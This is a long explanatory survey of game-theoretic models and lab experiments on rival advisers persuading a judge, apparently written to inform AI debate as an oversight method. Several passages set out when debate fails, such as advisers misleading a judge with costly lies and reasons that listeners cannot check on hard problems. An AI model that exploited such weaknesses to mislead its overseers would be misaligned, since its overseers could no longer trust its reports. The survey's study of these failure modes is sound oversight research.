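With two possible states, Ravindran and Cui prove that the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium if and only if the advisers' payoffs are not a linear function of her belief. With more than two states, the same must hold for every pair. When she has narrowed the question to any two states, some adviser's payoff must vary nonlinearly with the probabilities she assigns them. The theorem also needs mild technical assumptions. There is always an equilibrium in which every adviser runs a perfect test and the judge learns the truth, but it is much more reassuring to know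 that she learns it in every equilibrium.

The exception is when payoffs are linear. Suppose an arbitrator divides a disputed sum in proportion to her belief, so that a claimant she thinks is 70% likely to be right gets 70% of the money. A test can raise or lower her belief, but her average belief after the test equals her belief before it. Neither side can expect to gain or lose from a test, so there is an equilibrium in which neither commissions one and she learns nothing. Ravindran and Cui call linear payoffs a knife-edge case, because even slight curvature in the payoffs removes this equilibrium. However, a contest designer could choose linear payoffs on purpose, since paying each side in proportion to the judge's stated confidence looks fair and gives finer feedback than a win or a loss. The eight-vote rewards in Kenton and colleagues' training runs would come close to this case if the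 share of votes matched the judge's confidence.

A judge who must choose one of a few actions usually avoids this problem, because she learns whatever would change her decision, even if she doesn't learn everything. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, an oil lobby and an environmental lobby commission reports for a politician. The threat from climate change may be low, medium or high, and she can pass no law, a weak law or a strong law. If she would pass the strong law for both a medium and a high threat, she may not learn which of the two it is, but she always learns whether it is low.

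The rivalry does not have to be perfectly zero-sum. As the advisers' payoffs approach zero-sum ones, every equilibrium approaches full revelation. When the payoffs are further from zero-sum, increasing the disagreement between two advisers can produce equilibria in which the judge learns strictly less.

Gentzkow and Kamenica published a very similar theorem about zero-sum advisers in 2017, with a stronger assumption about the tests. Their advisers can correlate their tests however they like, so one adviser can respond separately to every possible result of the other's test. Ravindran and Cui reach the same conclusion with independent tests, such as those run by two laboratories working separately, which give each adviser much less control. Ravindran and Cui also find that full revelation is at least as secure when the advisers choose at the same time as when they choose in turn. In the example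 with the two lawyers, taking turns worked better because the second lawyer had a single piece of proof and needed to know where to use it.

### Advisers with few tests, or with half the facts

Steps 1 and 2 assume that each adviser could settle the whole question alone. If neither can, adding a rival may leave the judge worse off.

Ravindran and Cui built an artificial example to show this. A judge starts out evenly divided between two possibilities. Alone, adviser 1 would run a test that moves her belief to 0.25 or 0.75, and adviser 2 would run one that moves it to 0.26 or 0.74. Each adviser gains at his own pair of beliefs and loses at his rival's. The only other test is nearly uninformative, but it is just strong enough to move her belief from 0.75 to 0.74 or from 0.74 to 0.75. With both advisers present, each runs this weak test, because it would spoil any more informative test the other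 might run. The judge ends up with a belief between about 0.47 and 0.53, although either adviser alone would have told her much more.

The advisers can avoid this outcome even with a narrow choice of tests. In a second example, lobbyists for and against a ban on household chemicals each employ a scientist, who can only repeat one standard test on as many people as the lobbyist pays for. If the number of people is unlimited, and each lobbyist can also choose the conclusive result that endless repetition would approach, the politician learns the truth in every equilibrium for almost all payoffs.

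More often, each adviser knows only part of the matter. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies, each of which can disclose how well its own drug works but not its rival's. Each drug works well for 20% of consumers. A firm can either let every consumer find out whether its drug works well for them, or reveal nothing. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. The table gives the percentage of all consumers who buy from each firm, with firm 1's first.

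| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 reveals nothing | 25, 25 | 40, 20 |
| Firm 1 reveals | 20, 40 | 34, 34 |

Each firm does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. If firm 1 alone reveals, four out of five of the consumers who always buy something learn that its drug does not work well for them and go to firm 2. So in the only equilibrium, consumers learn nothing. Competition reduces disclosure here. If the firms colluded, both would reveal, because disclosure would bring in some of the cautious half of the market and raise their combined share from 50% to 68%.

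This contest is not zero-sum, since the combined share varies, but making it zero-sum would not get the firms to reveal anything. Without the cautious consumers, the contest is exactly constant-sum, because one firm's sale is always the other's loss. If both firms reveal or neither does, each gets half the market. If only one reveals, it gets 20% and its rival gets 80%. Revealing nothing is still the better choice whatever the other firm does, so consumers learn nothing. The main problem is that each firm can test only its own product. When Gentzkow and Kamenica let the firms disclose the efficacy of each other's drugs as well, each wants to expose its rival, and full revelation is an equilibrium.

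They show more generally that competition is guaranteed to leave the judge no less informed than collusion, whatever the advisers want, if and only if each adviser alone can supply any additional information that they could all supply together. Two advisers who know different halves of a question don't meet this condition.

### When evidence costs money

Two parties who disagree completely about the verdict still share an interest in saving money. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) studies opposed parties who both know the right decision and can prove it, but have to pay to do so.

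Suppose damages can be anything from 0 to 100, and proving the right figure costs either side 10. If the judge awards 50 when neither side proves the figure, the defendant will prove it only when it is below 40, and the claimant only when it is above 60. Between 40 and 60, neither has enough to gain, so the judge's award may be wrong by up to 10. When moderate figures are the most common, many cases fall in this range. The judge may then do better to hear only the claimant. She would treat his silence as a sign that the damages were low, so he would prove any figure except a low one, and few cases have low figures. Emons and Fluet note that if proof were free, she would gain nothing by barring a party.

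Adding a second adviser can also reduce how much evidence each one gathers. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) models experts who must spend money or effort to acquire evidence and can then conceal it. Each expert acquires less when he expects the other to acquire more, so a judge may prefer to consult one biased expert even when she could add another with the opposite bias.

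A newer paper by Kartik, Lee and Suen, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), separates the cost of showing evidence from the cost of hiding it. It assumes that each adviser may have evidence of his own and that the judge cannot tell whether he does. When messages cost nothing, adding a second adviser does not change what the first discloses. When disclosure is costly, adding a second adviser makes the first disclose less.

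To see why, consider an adviser whose evidence is just good enough to justify the fee for showing it. If he stays silent, the judge will think worse of his case than the evidence warrants. But he expects a second adviser's evidence to move her closer to the truth on average, so silence would hurt him less, and he no longer finds the fee worth paying. This holds whichever way the second adviser is biased. The judge gains the second adviser's evidence but loses some of the first one's, and she can end up worse off overall, even if the two are opposed.

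If an adviser faces a penalty for concealment, the effect is reversed. An adviser who is only just willing to hide his evidence benefits when the judge thinks better of his case than she should, and he expects the second adviser's evidence to correct her. This makes hiding less attractive, so an additional adviser always helps the judge. In January 2015, for example, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Kartik and colleagues regard their results as a qualification of Shin's case for adversarial procedure, because disclosure is expensive in litigation. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), which also treats evidence as costly, similarly finds that neither well-informed partisans nor a neutral investigator is better overall.

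### When the judge can hear only a few facts

Evidence takes time to hear, even when it is easy to produce. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) asked what rules a judge should set when two informed rivals could prove more than she has time to take in. AI researchers use a similar restriction when they model debates in which advisers reveal one feature at a time.

In one of their examples, an expert has compared two television channels, A and B, and written five reports, each naming the better channel on one weekday. The judge wants to pick the channel that wins on most days, but she can see only two reports. Two advisers, one for each channel, know what all five reports contain, and each can show only reports that favour his own channel. The reports can form 32 possible patterns, and the judge wants a rule that leads her to the wrong channel in as few of them as possible.

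If only adviser A speaks and he wins by showing any two favourable reports, the rule makes 10 mistakes, one for each pattern in which exactly two reports favour him. A better rule requires him to show either two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday or favourable reports for both Thursday and Friday. That rule makes 4 mistakes, the minimum for a single speaker. If both advisers speak at the same time and show one report each, even the best rule makes 5 mistakes.

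The best rules have adviser A show one report and adviser B reply with one, and they make only 3 mistakes. This is one of them:

| A opens with | B wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If channel A is better on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, adviser A opens with Monday. Adviser B can win only by answering with the Tuesday report, but that report favours A, so B correctly loses. If channel A is better only on Monday and Wednesday, B can answer Monday with Tuesday and Wednesday with Thursday, so B correctly wins either way. The rule gives the wrong result when channel A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday, because adviser A wins with a minority of the days. It also fails when channel A is better on Monday, Wednesday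 and Friday, because B has an answer to each and wins even though channel A is better on most days.

The judge can learn from B's choice of reply, even though any exchange under this rule gives each side one report and so, taken literally, looks like a draw. If A opens with Monday and B replies with Wednesday, the judge can infer that B had no report from Tuesday to offer. Given how the two advisers play in the equilibrium Glazer and Rubinstein describe, she should then put a probability of 0.75 on channel A being better overall. If B replies with Tuesday, the probability is 0.2.

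As a result, two pieces of evidence may each fail to rebut the other. A wins if he opens with Monday and B replies with Wednesday, and also if he opens with Wednesday and B replies with Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has this property, although all five reports are equally informative.

They suspected that people already judge counterarguments in this way, and put some cases to students in Tel Aviv. When an opponent had quoted Tuesday's report, about 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's would be a better reply than Thursday's. In another case, an opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok, and 38 students had to reply with one city where it was improving. Half chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. A listener who hears about Brussels instead might suspect that education wasn't improving in Manila. The results of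 these small surveys fit the theory, but they don't establish that the students reasoned this way.

A rule as arbitrary as the one in the table would be hard to explain to the participants, so Glazer and Rubinstein also considered rules for the five cities that depend only on whether a city is in the Far East. In an exchange of arguments, the best such rule requires the reply to come from the same group as the opening, and the judge makes 7 mistakes. With rules this simple, the judge does better without the rival, making only 4 mistakes when a single speaker must show two cities from the same group.

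All these rules let the advisers speak only by showing evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein mention in passing a rule that also lets adviser A make claims without proof. A names three days on which he says his channel is better, and B wins if he can show that one of these claims is false. If channel A is better on three days, A names them and B cannot refute any of them. Otherwise, any list of three contains a false claim, which B can expose with one report. The judge checks at most one fact and never makes a mistake.

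## When lying is possible but costly

Most advisers can lie, but lying costs them something. An accountant who falsifies a ledger has to spend time and effort on it, and he may lose his licence if caught. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, counts time, effort and lost credibility among the costs of misreporting. Such costs can make an adviser's word informative even when the judge cannot check it.

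### When a lie pays

An adviser gains by lying if the expected benefit of being believed exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. Suppose a surveyor earns a $10,000 bonus if a house sells, and hiding the damp in the cellar would raise the chance of a sale from 30% to 70%. The lie is worth $4,000 to him on average. If an inspector later rechecks one survey in ten and fines liars $20,000, the expected penalty is only $2,000, so the surveyor lies. He would lose by lying if the fine exceeded $40,000, or if the inspector rechecked more than one survey in five.

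Now suppose the bonus is $100,000. The lie is then worth $40,000, so a $20,000 fine would not deter it even if the inspector rechecked every survey. If the inspector rechecked one survey in ten, the fine would have to exceed $400,000, which few surveyors could pay. If the surveyor can pay at most $50,000, the inspector has to recheck more than 80% of surveys.

The inspector may also fine honest surveyors by mistake. If he fines 10% of liars and 6% of honest surveyors, lying raises the risk of a fine by only four percentage points, so the fine has to exceed $100,000 to deter a lie worth $4,000. If he fined both groups at the same rate, no fine, however large, would deter lying.

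The gain from lying also depends on how much the listener trusts the adviser. If surveyors always told the truth, buyers would believe every survey, so a surveyor would gain the most from lying. This makes it hard to eliminate lying with a moderate penalty.

Boudreau and McCubbins found that penalties for lying, or the threat of verification, improved listeners' decisions further. Courts seem to make little use of such penalties. In *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet (2007) note that perjury cases are very rare even though slanted testimony is widespread, and mention New York police officers who lied under oath so often that they called it "testilying".

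### Two advisers who pay to exaggerate

In Vaccari's model, two opposed advisers face a larger penalty the further their reports are from the truth. Suppose a judge must approve or reject a bridge. The truth is a number, positive if the bridge is worth building and higher the better the bridge is. A builder wants approval and a ferry company wants rejection, whatever the number. Both know the true number, and each privately reports a number to the judge. In Vaccari's own example, multiplied here by 100, winning is worth 100 to each adviser, and each point between an adviser's report and the truth subtracts 1 from that adviser's payoff. This penalty applies whether the adviser wins or loses.

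When lying costs money, the judge can't ignore the advisers in equilibrium, although she could when talk was free. If she ignored them, they would save money by telling the truth, and then she should listen. But the advisers can't always be truthful in equilibrium either. If she believed every report, the builder would report a true value of −1 as +1, paying 2 to win 100.

Vaccari concentrates on what he calls adversarial equilibria. In the example, the judge approves the bridge if the average of the two reports is zero or more, so when the reports point in opposite directions, she follows the more extreme one. If the true value is 60, the ferry company would have to report less than −60 to win. That lie would cost more than 120, which is more than the prize, so the company tells the truth and the builder has no need to exaggerate. Both companies tell the truth whenever the true value is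 above 50 or below −50. If the prize doubled, these limits would be 100 and −100, because larger lies would be worth their cost.

Suppose instead that the true value is 25. If the builder told the truth, the ferry company could win by reporting −30, at a cost of 55. The builder could defeat that by reporting 40, and the ferry company could go lower still. Eventually the builder's claim would cost too much to beat, and the ferry company would give up and tell the truth. The builder could then tell the truth too, and the cycle would start again. No fixed pair of reports is stable, so each adviser has to be unpredictable. Each tells the truth half the time. The other half, the builder reports a number between 25 and 75, and the ferry company one between −75 and −25, with every number in the range equally likely.

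If the ferry company tells the truth, both reports are positive, and the judge learns the bridge's exact value from the ferry company's report because the company would never lie to make the bridge look better. If the ferry company lies, the judge rejects a good bridge whenever the company's report is more extreme than the builder's. The table follows from these strategies.

| True value | Chance that each adviser lies | Chance that the judge is wrong | Average total spent on lies |
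|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 48% | 80 |
| 25 | 50% | 37.5% | 50 |
| 40 | 20% | 18% | 20 |
| 50 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The judge makes most of her mistakes when the bridge is only just worth building, and the advisers also spend the most on lies in those cases. When the bridge's net value is close to zero, they spend almost as much as the prize is worth.

The adviser with the better case lies as often as his rival, but his lies cost him less. When the true value is 25, a report of 60 costs the builder 35, and a report of −60 costs the ferry company 85. This difference favours the truth. If both reports cost 85, or both cost nothing, the judge would have no reason to expect the better case to win.

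The judge's rule is not a best response to the advisers' strategies, although Vaccari presents it as one. When the advisers disagree about whether the bridge is worth building, the more extreme report is always a lie, while the other may be true. With a true value of 25, they disagree half the time, and she then picks the wrong side in three cases out of four. Wherever the advisers sometimes lie, she is wrong in at least half of their disagreements, and in more than half unless the value is exactly zero, so she would do better to toss a coin. The figures in the table therefore describe a judge who has committed to the rule, as in Kovařík and Carey's approach, where the judge's way of deciding is part of the game. If she could change her mind, she would drop the rule, and the advisers would then lie differently.

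Vaccari also finds equilibria in which the judge is always right. In one, the builder reports 100 whenever the true value is between 0 and 100, the ferry company always tells the truth, and the judge approves only if the builder reports at least 100. She can rely on such a report because it would cost the builder more than the prize if the bridge were not worth building. Vaccari doubts that this equilibrium would last. Suppose the true value were 25 and the builder saved his money by reporting it truthfully, as the ferry company does. The judge's rule would require her to reject the bridge, even though the ferry company would not have reported 25 if the true value were negative. If she instead inferred that the bridge was worth building and approved it, the builder would stop exaggerating.

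### Experts who always contradict each other

*Dueling experts and imperfect verification* (Yee, 2008) models a trial in which the two sides' experts always contradict each other, unlike the advisers in the bridge example, who sometimes agree. Each expert can produce good evidence, which bears on the question, or bad evidence, which has no value. An expert produces good evidence if it supports his side. Otherwise, he produces bad evidence and testifies for his side anyway. Even though the experts never agree, one of them always shows the judge whatever good evidence is available.

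But the judge sometimes mistakes good evidence for bad, or bad for good. In Yee's model, the accuracy of her verdicts depends on how well she can tell the two apart and on how persuasive the experts are when they have good evidence. It doesn't depend on how likely the experts are to have good evidence, as long as that probability is neither zero nor one.

A simplified calculation shows how the judge's mistakes affect her rulings. Suppose the two experts are equally likely to be right, and the one who is right has the good evidence. The judge assesses each expert's evidence separately. If she accepts only one expert's evidence, she rules for that expert. Otherwise, she tosses a coin.

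| Good evidence she accepts | Bad evidence she accepts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |

In the middle row, the judge accepts only the good evidence in 56% of cases (80% of 70%). In another 38% she accepts both or neither and flips a coin, which is right half the time, so she is right in 75% of cases overall. The last judge accepts good evidence as often as the second, but she learns nothing because she accepts bad evidence just as often. A judge's accuracy depends on the gap between the two rates, just as the surveyor's fine worked only because a liar's risk was higher than an honest man's.

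In all three rows, the experts contradict each other in every case, while accuracy ranges from 50% to 95%. So contradiction does not show that the contest has failed, and it is a problem only when the judge treats a disagreement as a draw. Vanderbilt University's *Conflicting expert witnesses can give inaccurate view of science* (2012) gives the example of a trial about whether the earth is round. If 99 of 100 available experts think it is, and each side calls one expert, the jury sees an even split. The jury cannot tell from this how many other experts agree with each witness, so it has to judge the evidence itself. The round-earth side then has an advantage only if its case is easier to argue convincingly than a false one.

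### Whether the extra accuracy is worth the cost

Even when rivalry helps the judge, the advisers may spend more on persuading her than the improvement is worth. Zywicki describes how the economist Gordon Tullock criticised common-law courts on these grounds, contrasting their adversary system with the inquisitorial one. Under the adversary system, opposing parties duplicate each other's costs, and much of what each spends only cancels out the other's spending. In the bridge example with a true value of 25, the two advisers together spend half the value of the prize on lies, and the judge is still wrong 37.5% of the time.

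*Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) measured this trade-off with 192 students in Trento. In each round, two advisers saw a number between −100 and 100, and a judge guessed whether it was positive or negative. One adviser always earned 800 points more if the judge guessed positive, and the other if the judge guessed negative. Exaggerating the number cost an adviser about 8 points of pay per unit. The judge earned 600 points for a right answer and 200 for a wrong one. In some sessions both advisers reported to the judge, and in others only one did.

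| | One adviser reports | Both report |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Average points spent on lies per round | 86 | 182 |

The second adviser made no statistically significant difference to the judge's earnings. Even taken at face value, an extra 1.8 percentage points of accuracy was worth only about 7 points to her, while the advisers spent an extra 96 points on lies. For the gain to cover that cost, a right answer would have to be worth over 5,000 points more than a wrong one, instead of 400. The experiment suggests that the gain from rivalry can be very small when both advisers know the same facts. It doesn't show that rivalry is wasteful in general, because the stakes could easily be high enough in a murder trial or a decision about whether a drug is safe.

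Judges who heard both advisers were right 95% of the time when the two reports had the same sign, and 49% when they conflicted. Overall, they were right more often than the 62% that Vaccari's adversarial equilibrium predicts, at least partly because the advisers lied less than predicted. When the number favoured the other side, they tried to mislead the judge in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with a predicted 60%.

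Rivalry doesn't always increase spending on lies. Emons and Fluet analyse a dispute over damages in which the judge can award any sum. Suppose it costs a party $500 to overstate the damages by $1,000, and $125 to overstate them by $500. If the judge hears only the claimant, the claimant overstates the damages by $1,000. The judge knows this and subtracts $1,000, so the award is correct. The claimant would lose money by telling the truth, because the judge would still subtract $1,000. He therefore exaggerates as much as he would if the judge believed him.

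If she hears both parties and takes the average, each has only half as much influence on the award. The claimant now overstates the damages by $500 and the defendant understates them by $500, so the award is still correct. Each lie costs $125, for a total of $250, compared with $500 when she hears only the claimant. But each party also pays a fixed cost to appear in court, so hearing both is cheaper only if that cost is below $250 per party. Emons and Fluet conclude that Tullock's criticism needs qualifying. They also find an equilibrium in which the parties speak in turn and neither lies, because the second would answer any exaggeration with one of his own. But the parties might still settle on the equilibrium in which both exaggerate.

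In these equilibria the judge can correct for exaggeration because each true figure leads to a different report. Vaccari explains that this is harder when the verdict is yes or no, because an adviser only has to push the judge past the point where she changes her mind. A debate in which the judge picks a winner also has only two possible verdicts, so it is more like the bridge decision than the dispute over damages.

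Shin expected his case for adversarial procedure to weaken if the parties could falsify evidence. Vaccari argues that he was right whenever lying has a finite cost, because rivalry then no longer guarantees the truth and an independent investigation could do better. Kim (2015), in *Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, finds that a judge decides more accurately with an expert she appointed than with the same amount of advice from an expert hired by one of the parties. However, a party may be willing to hire an expert when the judge is reluctant to pay for one. The choice therefore depends partly on how much expert advice costs, and partisan testimony may be worth having if the judge would otherwise have no expert.

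## Experiments with paid human experts

The models discussed so far assume that advisers lie whenever they gain from it and that every player can work out what the others will do. Experimenters have tested both assumptions by paying students to play the advisers and the judge. In some of these experiments advisers can lie for free, in others lying costs them money, and in one they cannot lie.

### A friend and an enemy, unlabelled

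Boudreau and McCubbins recruited 324 students at a large public university to answer mathematics problems from the SAT, an American college-entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second limit. Students gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter drew two students at random before each problem, showed them the right answer, and had each report "a" or "b" to the rest, usually 11 people.

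The friendly adviser gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly. The hostile adviser's pay was the reverse. The listeners knew they were hearing one of each, but not which was which. Everyone sat behind partitions, and the experimenter passed on the reports so that listeners could get no clues from the advisers' voices. A new draw for each problem kept the advisers from building up reputations.

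In the basic version lying carried no penalty, so theory predicts that the listeners will do no better than the control group. The paper's abstract reports the opposite, that competition "induces enough truth telling to allow jurors to improve their decisions". The detailed results are weaker. Hearing the two rivals raised the chance of a correct answer by 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 28 points. The listeners earned about 6 cents more per problem than the control group, which was also not a significant difference. The gain in correct answers is significant in one of the regressions. But a listener who hears advice may guess where he would otherwise have left a blank, which produces more correct answers even if his guesses are no better than chance and earn him nothing on average.

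Almost all the improvement came from problems on which both advisers told the truth. Listeners were 37 percentage points more likely to be right on those problems than on the others. When at least one adviser lied, listeners earned no more than people working alone. The earnings estimates imply that both advisers were truthful on a little over a quarter of the problems.

The listeners apparently followed a simple rule of believing any answer that both advisers gave. The rule worked well because both advisers lied on only two occasions. In equilibrium it should not work, because a hostile adviser would never agree with a truthful rival. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the students brought the rule from everyday life.

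A hostile adviser lost money by telling the truth. His pay was the listeners' total earnings with the sign reversed, and each listener earned about 25 cents more when both reports were true. With 11 listeners, he gave up roughly $2.75 by agreeing with a truthful rival instead of contradicting him. So the judge's gain in the basic version depended on some advisers acting against their own financial interest, and that behavior is hard to attribute to the rivalry.

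### Fines and checks

In other sessions, the experimenter fined an adviser $15, $5 or $1 for every lie. With 11 listeners, the hostile adviser's pay ranged from a loss of $5.50, if everyone answered correctly, to a gain of $5.50, if everyone answered wrongly. A lie could therefore gain him at most $11, so under the $15 fine he would always do better by telling the truth.

The smaller fines don't guarantee this. Each listener who switches from the right answer to the wrong one is worth $1 to the hostile adviser, so a lie is profitable if it misleads at least two people when the fine is $1, or at least six when the fine is $5.

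In some sessions, the experimenter also checked the reports and silently replaced every false one with the right answer before the listeners heard it. In others he did this only when a die came up 1, 2 or 3, so the listeners knew there was a 50% chance of a check but not whether one had taken place. Some versions fined advisers $1 or $2 if a check exposed their lie.

The table shows changes in percentage points, relative to plain competition for truthful reports and to people who worked alone for correct answers. An asterisk marks an estimate whose confidence interval includes zero.

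| Version | Truthful reports | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition only | – | +14* |
| $15 fine | +44 | +56 |
| $5 fine | +45 | +50 |
| $1 fine | +41 | +51 |
| Certain check, no fine | +22* | +54 |
| Certain check, $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Certain check, $2 fine | all truthful | +60 |
| 50% check, no fine | +5* | +23 |
| 50% check, $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
| 50% check, $2 fine | +35 | +40 |
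| Advisers give reasons, free | −11* | +44 |
| Advisers give reasons, $1 each | −5* | +43 |

The $1 fine had almost the same effect as the $15 fine. Boudreau and McCubbins point out that on an easy problem a lie would fool few people and the liar would still pay the fine. That can't be the whole explanation if a typical lie in the basic version was worth about $2.75. Perhaps the fine also marked lying as an offence, so advisers who disliked breaking rules stopped lying. The large fine may also have been more effective, but the experiment was too small to detect the difference. The analysis covers 492 reports, or about 45 for each version, and the interval for the $1 fine runs from 15 to 67 points.

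Checking reports had much less effect on the advisers when lies carried no fine. When the experimenter corrected every false report, advisers had nothing to gain or lose by lying, and some lied anyway. The listeners still benefited because they heard only true answers.

Even those listeners did not answer every problem correctly. Some participants who had behaved oddly told the experimenter afterwards that they had been bored, had made a mistake, or had wanted to see what would happen. Boudreau and McCubbins cite an earlier experiment in which Lupia and McCubbins paid people to predict that a coin would land heads, whether or not it did, and only 86% did so. A shortfall of this size is therefore normal in the laboratory and does not have to be explained by strategic behaviour.

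The fines are hard to copy outside the laboratory because the experimenter already knew the right answer to every problem and could detect every lie. An overseer who knew that much would not need advisers. The 50% check with a $1 fine is a little closer to practice, and it raised truthful reports by 41 points even though the expected penalty for a lie was only 50 cents. But it still requires someone who can establish the truth about half the problems.

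### What reasons add

The last two versions had no fines or checks, but an adviser who recommended an answer had to give a reason for it. He could pick one from a short list of correct and incorrect reasons or write his own. Each adviser had up to three turns and could reply to the other, but neither could change his answer. The listeners then read a transcript and had 60 seconds to decide. This format resembles debate between AI systems more closely than the other versions do.

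Giving reasons did not make the advisers more truthful. The friendly adviser always told the truth and the hostile adviser always lied, so they contradicted each other on every problem. The listeners were still 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone, and 43 points more likely when each statement cost the adviser $1. However, they earned only 13 to 15 cents more per problem than the control group, compared with 29 cents more under the $15 fine.

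Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted that advisers' reasons would not help listeners unless a reason was clear enough for them to check the answer themselves. That exception probably explains the result. A step in a calculation is right or wrong whoever offers it, so a listener can use it without knowing which adviser is on her side.

If so, reasons should help less when the mathematics is harder. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, returned to the same experiments to check this. They counted a problem as difficult if fewer than half of the control group got it right, and divided the listeners at the median SAT mathematics score. The table shows estimated earnings in cents per problem. A perfect listener would earn 50, but a few estimates are higher because they come from a regression.

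| Version | Easy problems | Difficult problems | Weaker listeners | Stronger listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 29 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Competition only | 25 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Reasons, free | 45 | 12 | 27 | 34 |
| $1 fine | 44 | 36 | 28 | 32 |
| $15 fine | 53 | 40 | 35 | 36 |

On easy problems, listeners who heard the advisers exchange reasons earned close to the maximum. On difficult ones, they earned 12 cents, about the same as listeners who heard only "a" or "b". Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most people couldn't follow the reasons, or that the advisers had stopped arguing about mathematics and started accusing each other of lying. Fines helped on both kinds of problem because a listener who trusts the advisers doesn't need to follow the mathematics. The result on difficult problems is a serious warning for debate as an oversight method, which is meant to help with questions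 that the judge cannot answer alone.

Stronger and weaker listeners both gained 18 cents from the exchange when reasons were free, so the gap between them was still 7 cents, the same as without advice. The paper also reports that reasons closed this gap, but only because the estimate with free reasons is too imprecise to rule out zero, which doesn't show that the gap closed.

Some of the finer comparisons are unreliable. With a 50% check, listeners earned 43 cents on difficult problems when the fine was $1 but only 14 cents when it was $2. The bigger fine is unlikely to have made the advice so much worse, and the difference may come from which problems happened to be in each version.

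### One adviser or two, when lies cost money

Boudreau and McCubbins compared two advisers with none. Measuring what rivalry adds requires a comparison with a single adviser, which Albertazzi and colleagues made in an experiment in Trento. Advisers in that experiment had to pay more the more they exaggerated. Adding a second adviser with the opposite interest raised the judge's accuracy only from 72.2% to 74.0%.

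The advisers became a little less honest when they had a rival. The share of exactly truthful reports fell from 56.5% to 49.2%. Each adviser who reported spent around 90 points a round on lies with or without a rival, but his lies succeeded less often when he had one. Rivalry reduced the three players' combined payoff by about 4%, from about 2,003 points a round with one adviser to about 1,914 with two. The advisers bore the whole loss, while the judge earned slightly more.

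As in the mathematics experiment, the judge learned most when the advisers agreed. Judging from the published percentages, the two reports had the same sign in a little over half of the rounds. By a rough calculation from the same percentages, judges were right in about half of the rounds where the signs differed, and would have been right in only about four out of ten if they had always followed the more extreme report, as Vaccari's adversarial equilibrium prescribes.

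One reason the second adviser added so little may be that single advisers were unexpectedly honest. In the least informative equilibrium, a lone adviser claims that the number favours his side in 95% of the cases where it does not, and the judge is right 53% of the time. The students made that false claim in 39% of such cases. If lone advisers had lied as often as in that equilibrium, and rivals had behaved as in the adversarial equilibrium, a second adviser would have raised the judge's accuracy from 53% to 62%.

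The games with one adviser and with two both have equilibria in which the judge is always right, so theory doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect. Sanesi and Vaccari have since proposed a single criterion for selecting an equilibrium in both games. Under it, the judge strictly gains from a second, rival adviser when the two have symmetric biases and lying costs, as they did in Trento. The experiment may therefore understate how much a rival helps the judge when advisers lie whenever lying benefits them.

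Other laboratory experiments have had mixed results when advisers face no penalty for lying. In the review by Albertazzi and colleagues, an experiment on questions with two dimensions, modelled on Battaglini's theory, found that two advisers conveyed more information than one. In two experiments on one-dimensional questions, adding a second adviser did not improve decisions, whether the advisers reported simultaneously or in turn.

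### When nobody can forge the evidence

The theoretical case for rivalry is strongest when zero-sum advisers choose what to test and the judge sees the result, because she should then learn everything. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested this prediction with 197 students at the University of Arizona, using a version of the game in which the advisers take turns.

A computer drew one ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and the judge earned money if she guessed its colour correctly. Nobody saw the ball. Adviser 1 won a prize if she guessed red, and adviser 2 won one if she guessed blue. Adviser 1's prize was larger, but this doesn't change either adviser's strategy, because each wants to win as often as possible.

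Each adviser could choose a perfect detector, a vague detector or none. A perfect detector always showed the true colour. Adviser 1's vague detector showed red for every red ball and for 20% of blue balls. Adviser 2's vague detector showed blue for every blue ball and for 20% of red balls. Adviser 1 chose first, and Adviser 2 saw Adviser 1's detector and its result before choosing his own. The judge saw both detectors and both results.

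Out of 100 rounds, 30 have a red ball. If adviser 1 has no rival, his vague detector shows red 44 times, for the 30 red balls and 14 of the blue ones. Most of those 44 balls are red, so the judge should guess red each time, and adviser 1 wins all 44 rounds. With a perfect detector, he would win only 30.

Adding a rival changes which detector adviser 1 should use. When adviser 1's vague detector shows red, adviser 2 can respond with his own vague detector, which shows blue for all 14 blue balls and for 6 of the 30 red ones. The ball is blue in 14 of these 20 conflicting rounds, so the judge should guess blue, which leaves adviser 1 with 24 wins. He would get 30 with the perfect detector, so he should use it, and the judge should never make a mistake.

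The students played 30 paid rounds in fixed roles, with new partners each round. Some sessions had only adviser 1, and the others had both advisers.

| | Adviser 1 alone | Both advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 chose the perfect detector | 25% | 34% |
| Adviser 1 chose the vague detector | 66% | 48% |
| Adviser 1 chose no detector | 9% | 17% |
| Accuracy of an ideal judge with the same evidence | 87.9% | 95.6% |
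| Judges' actual accuracy | 86% | 93% |

Rivalry halved the judges' error rate, from 14% to 7%. The gain was much clearer than in Trento, which fits the theory that rivalry helps more when evidence cannot be forged. But rivalry did not produce full revelation, because adviser 1 chose the perfect detector only about a third of the time.

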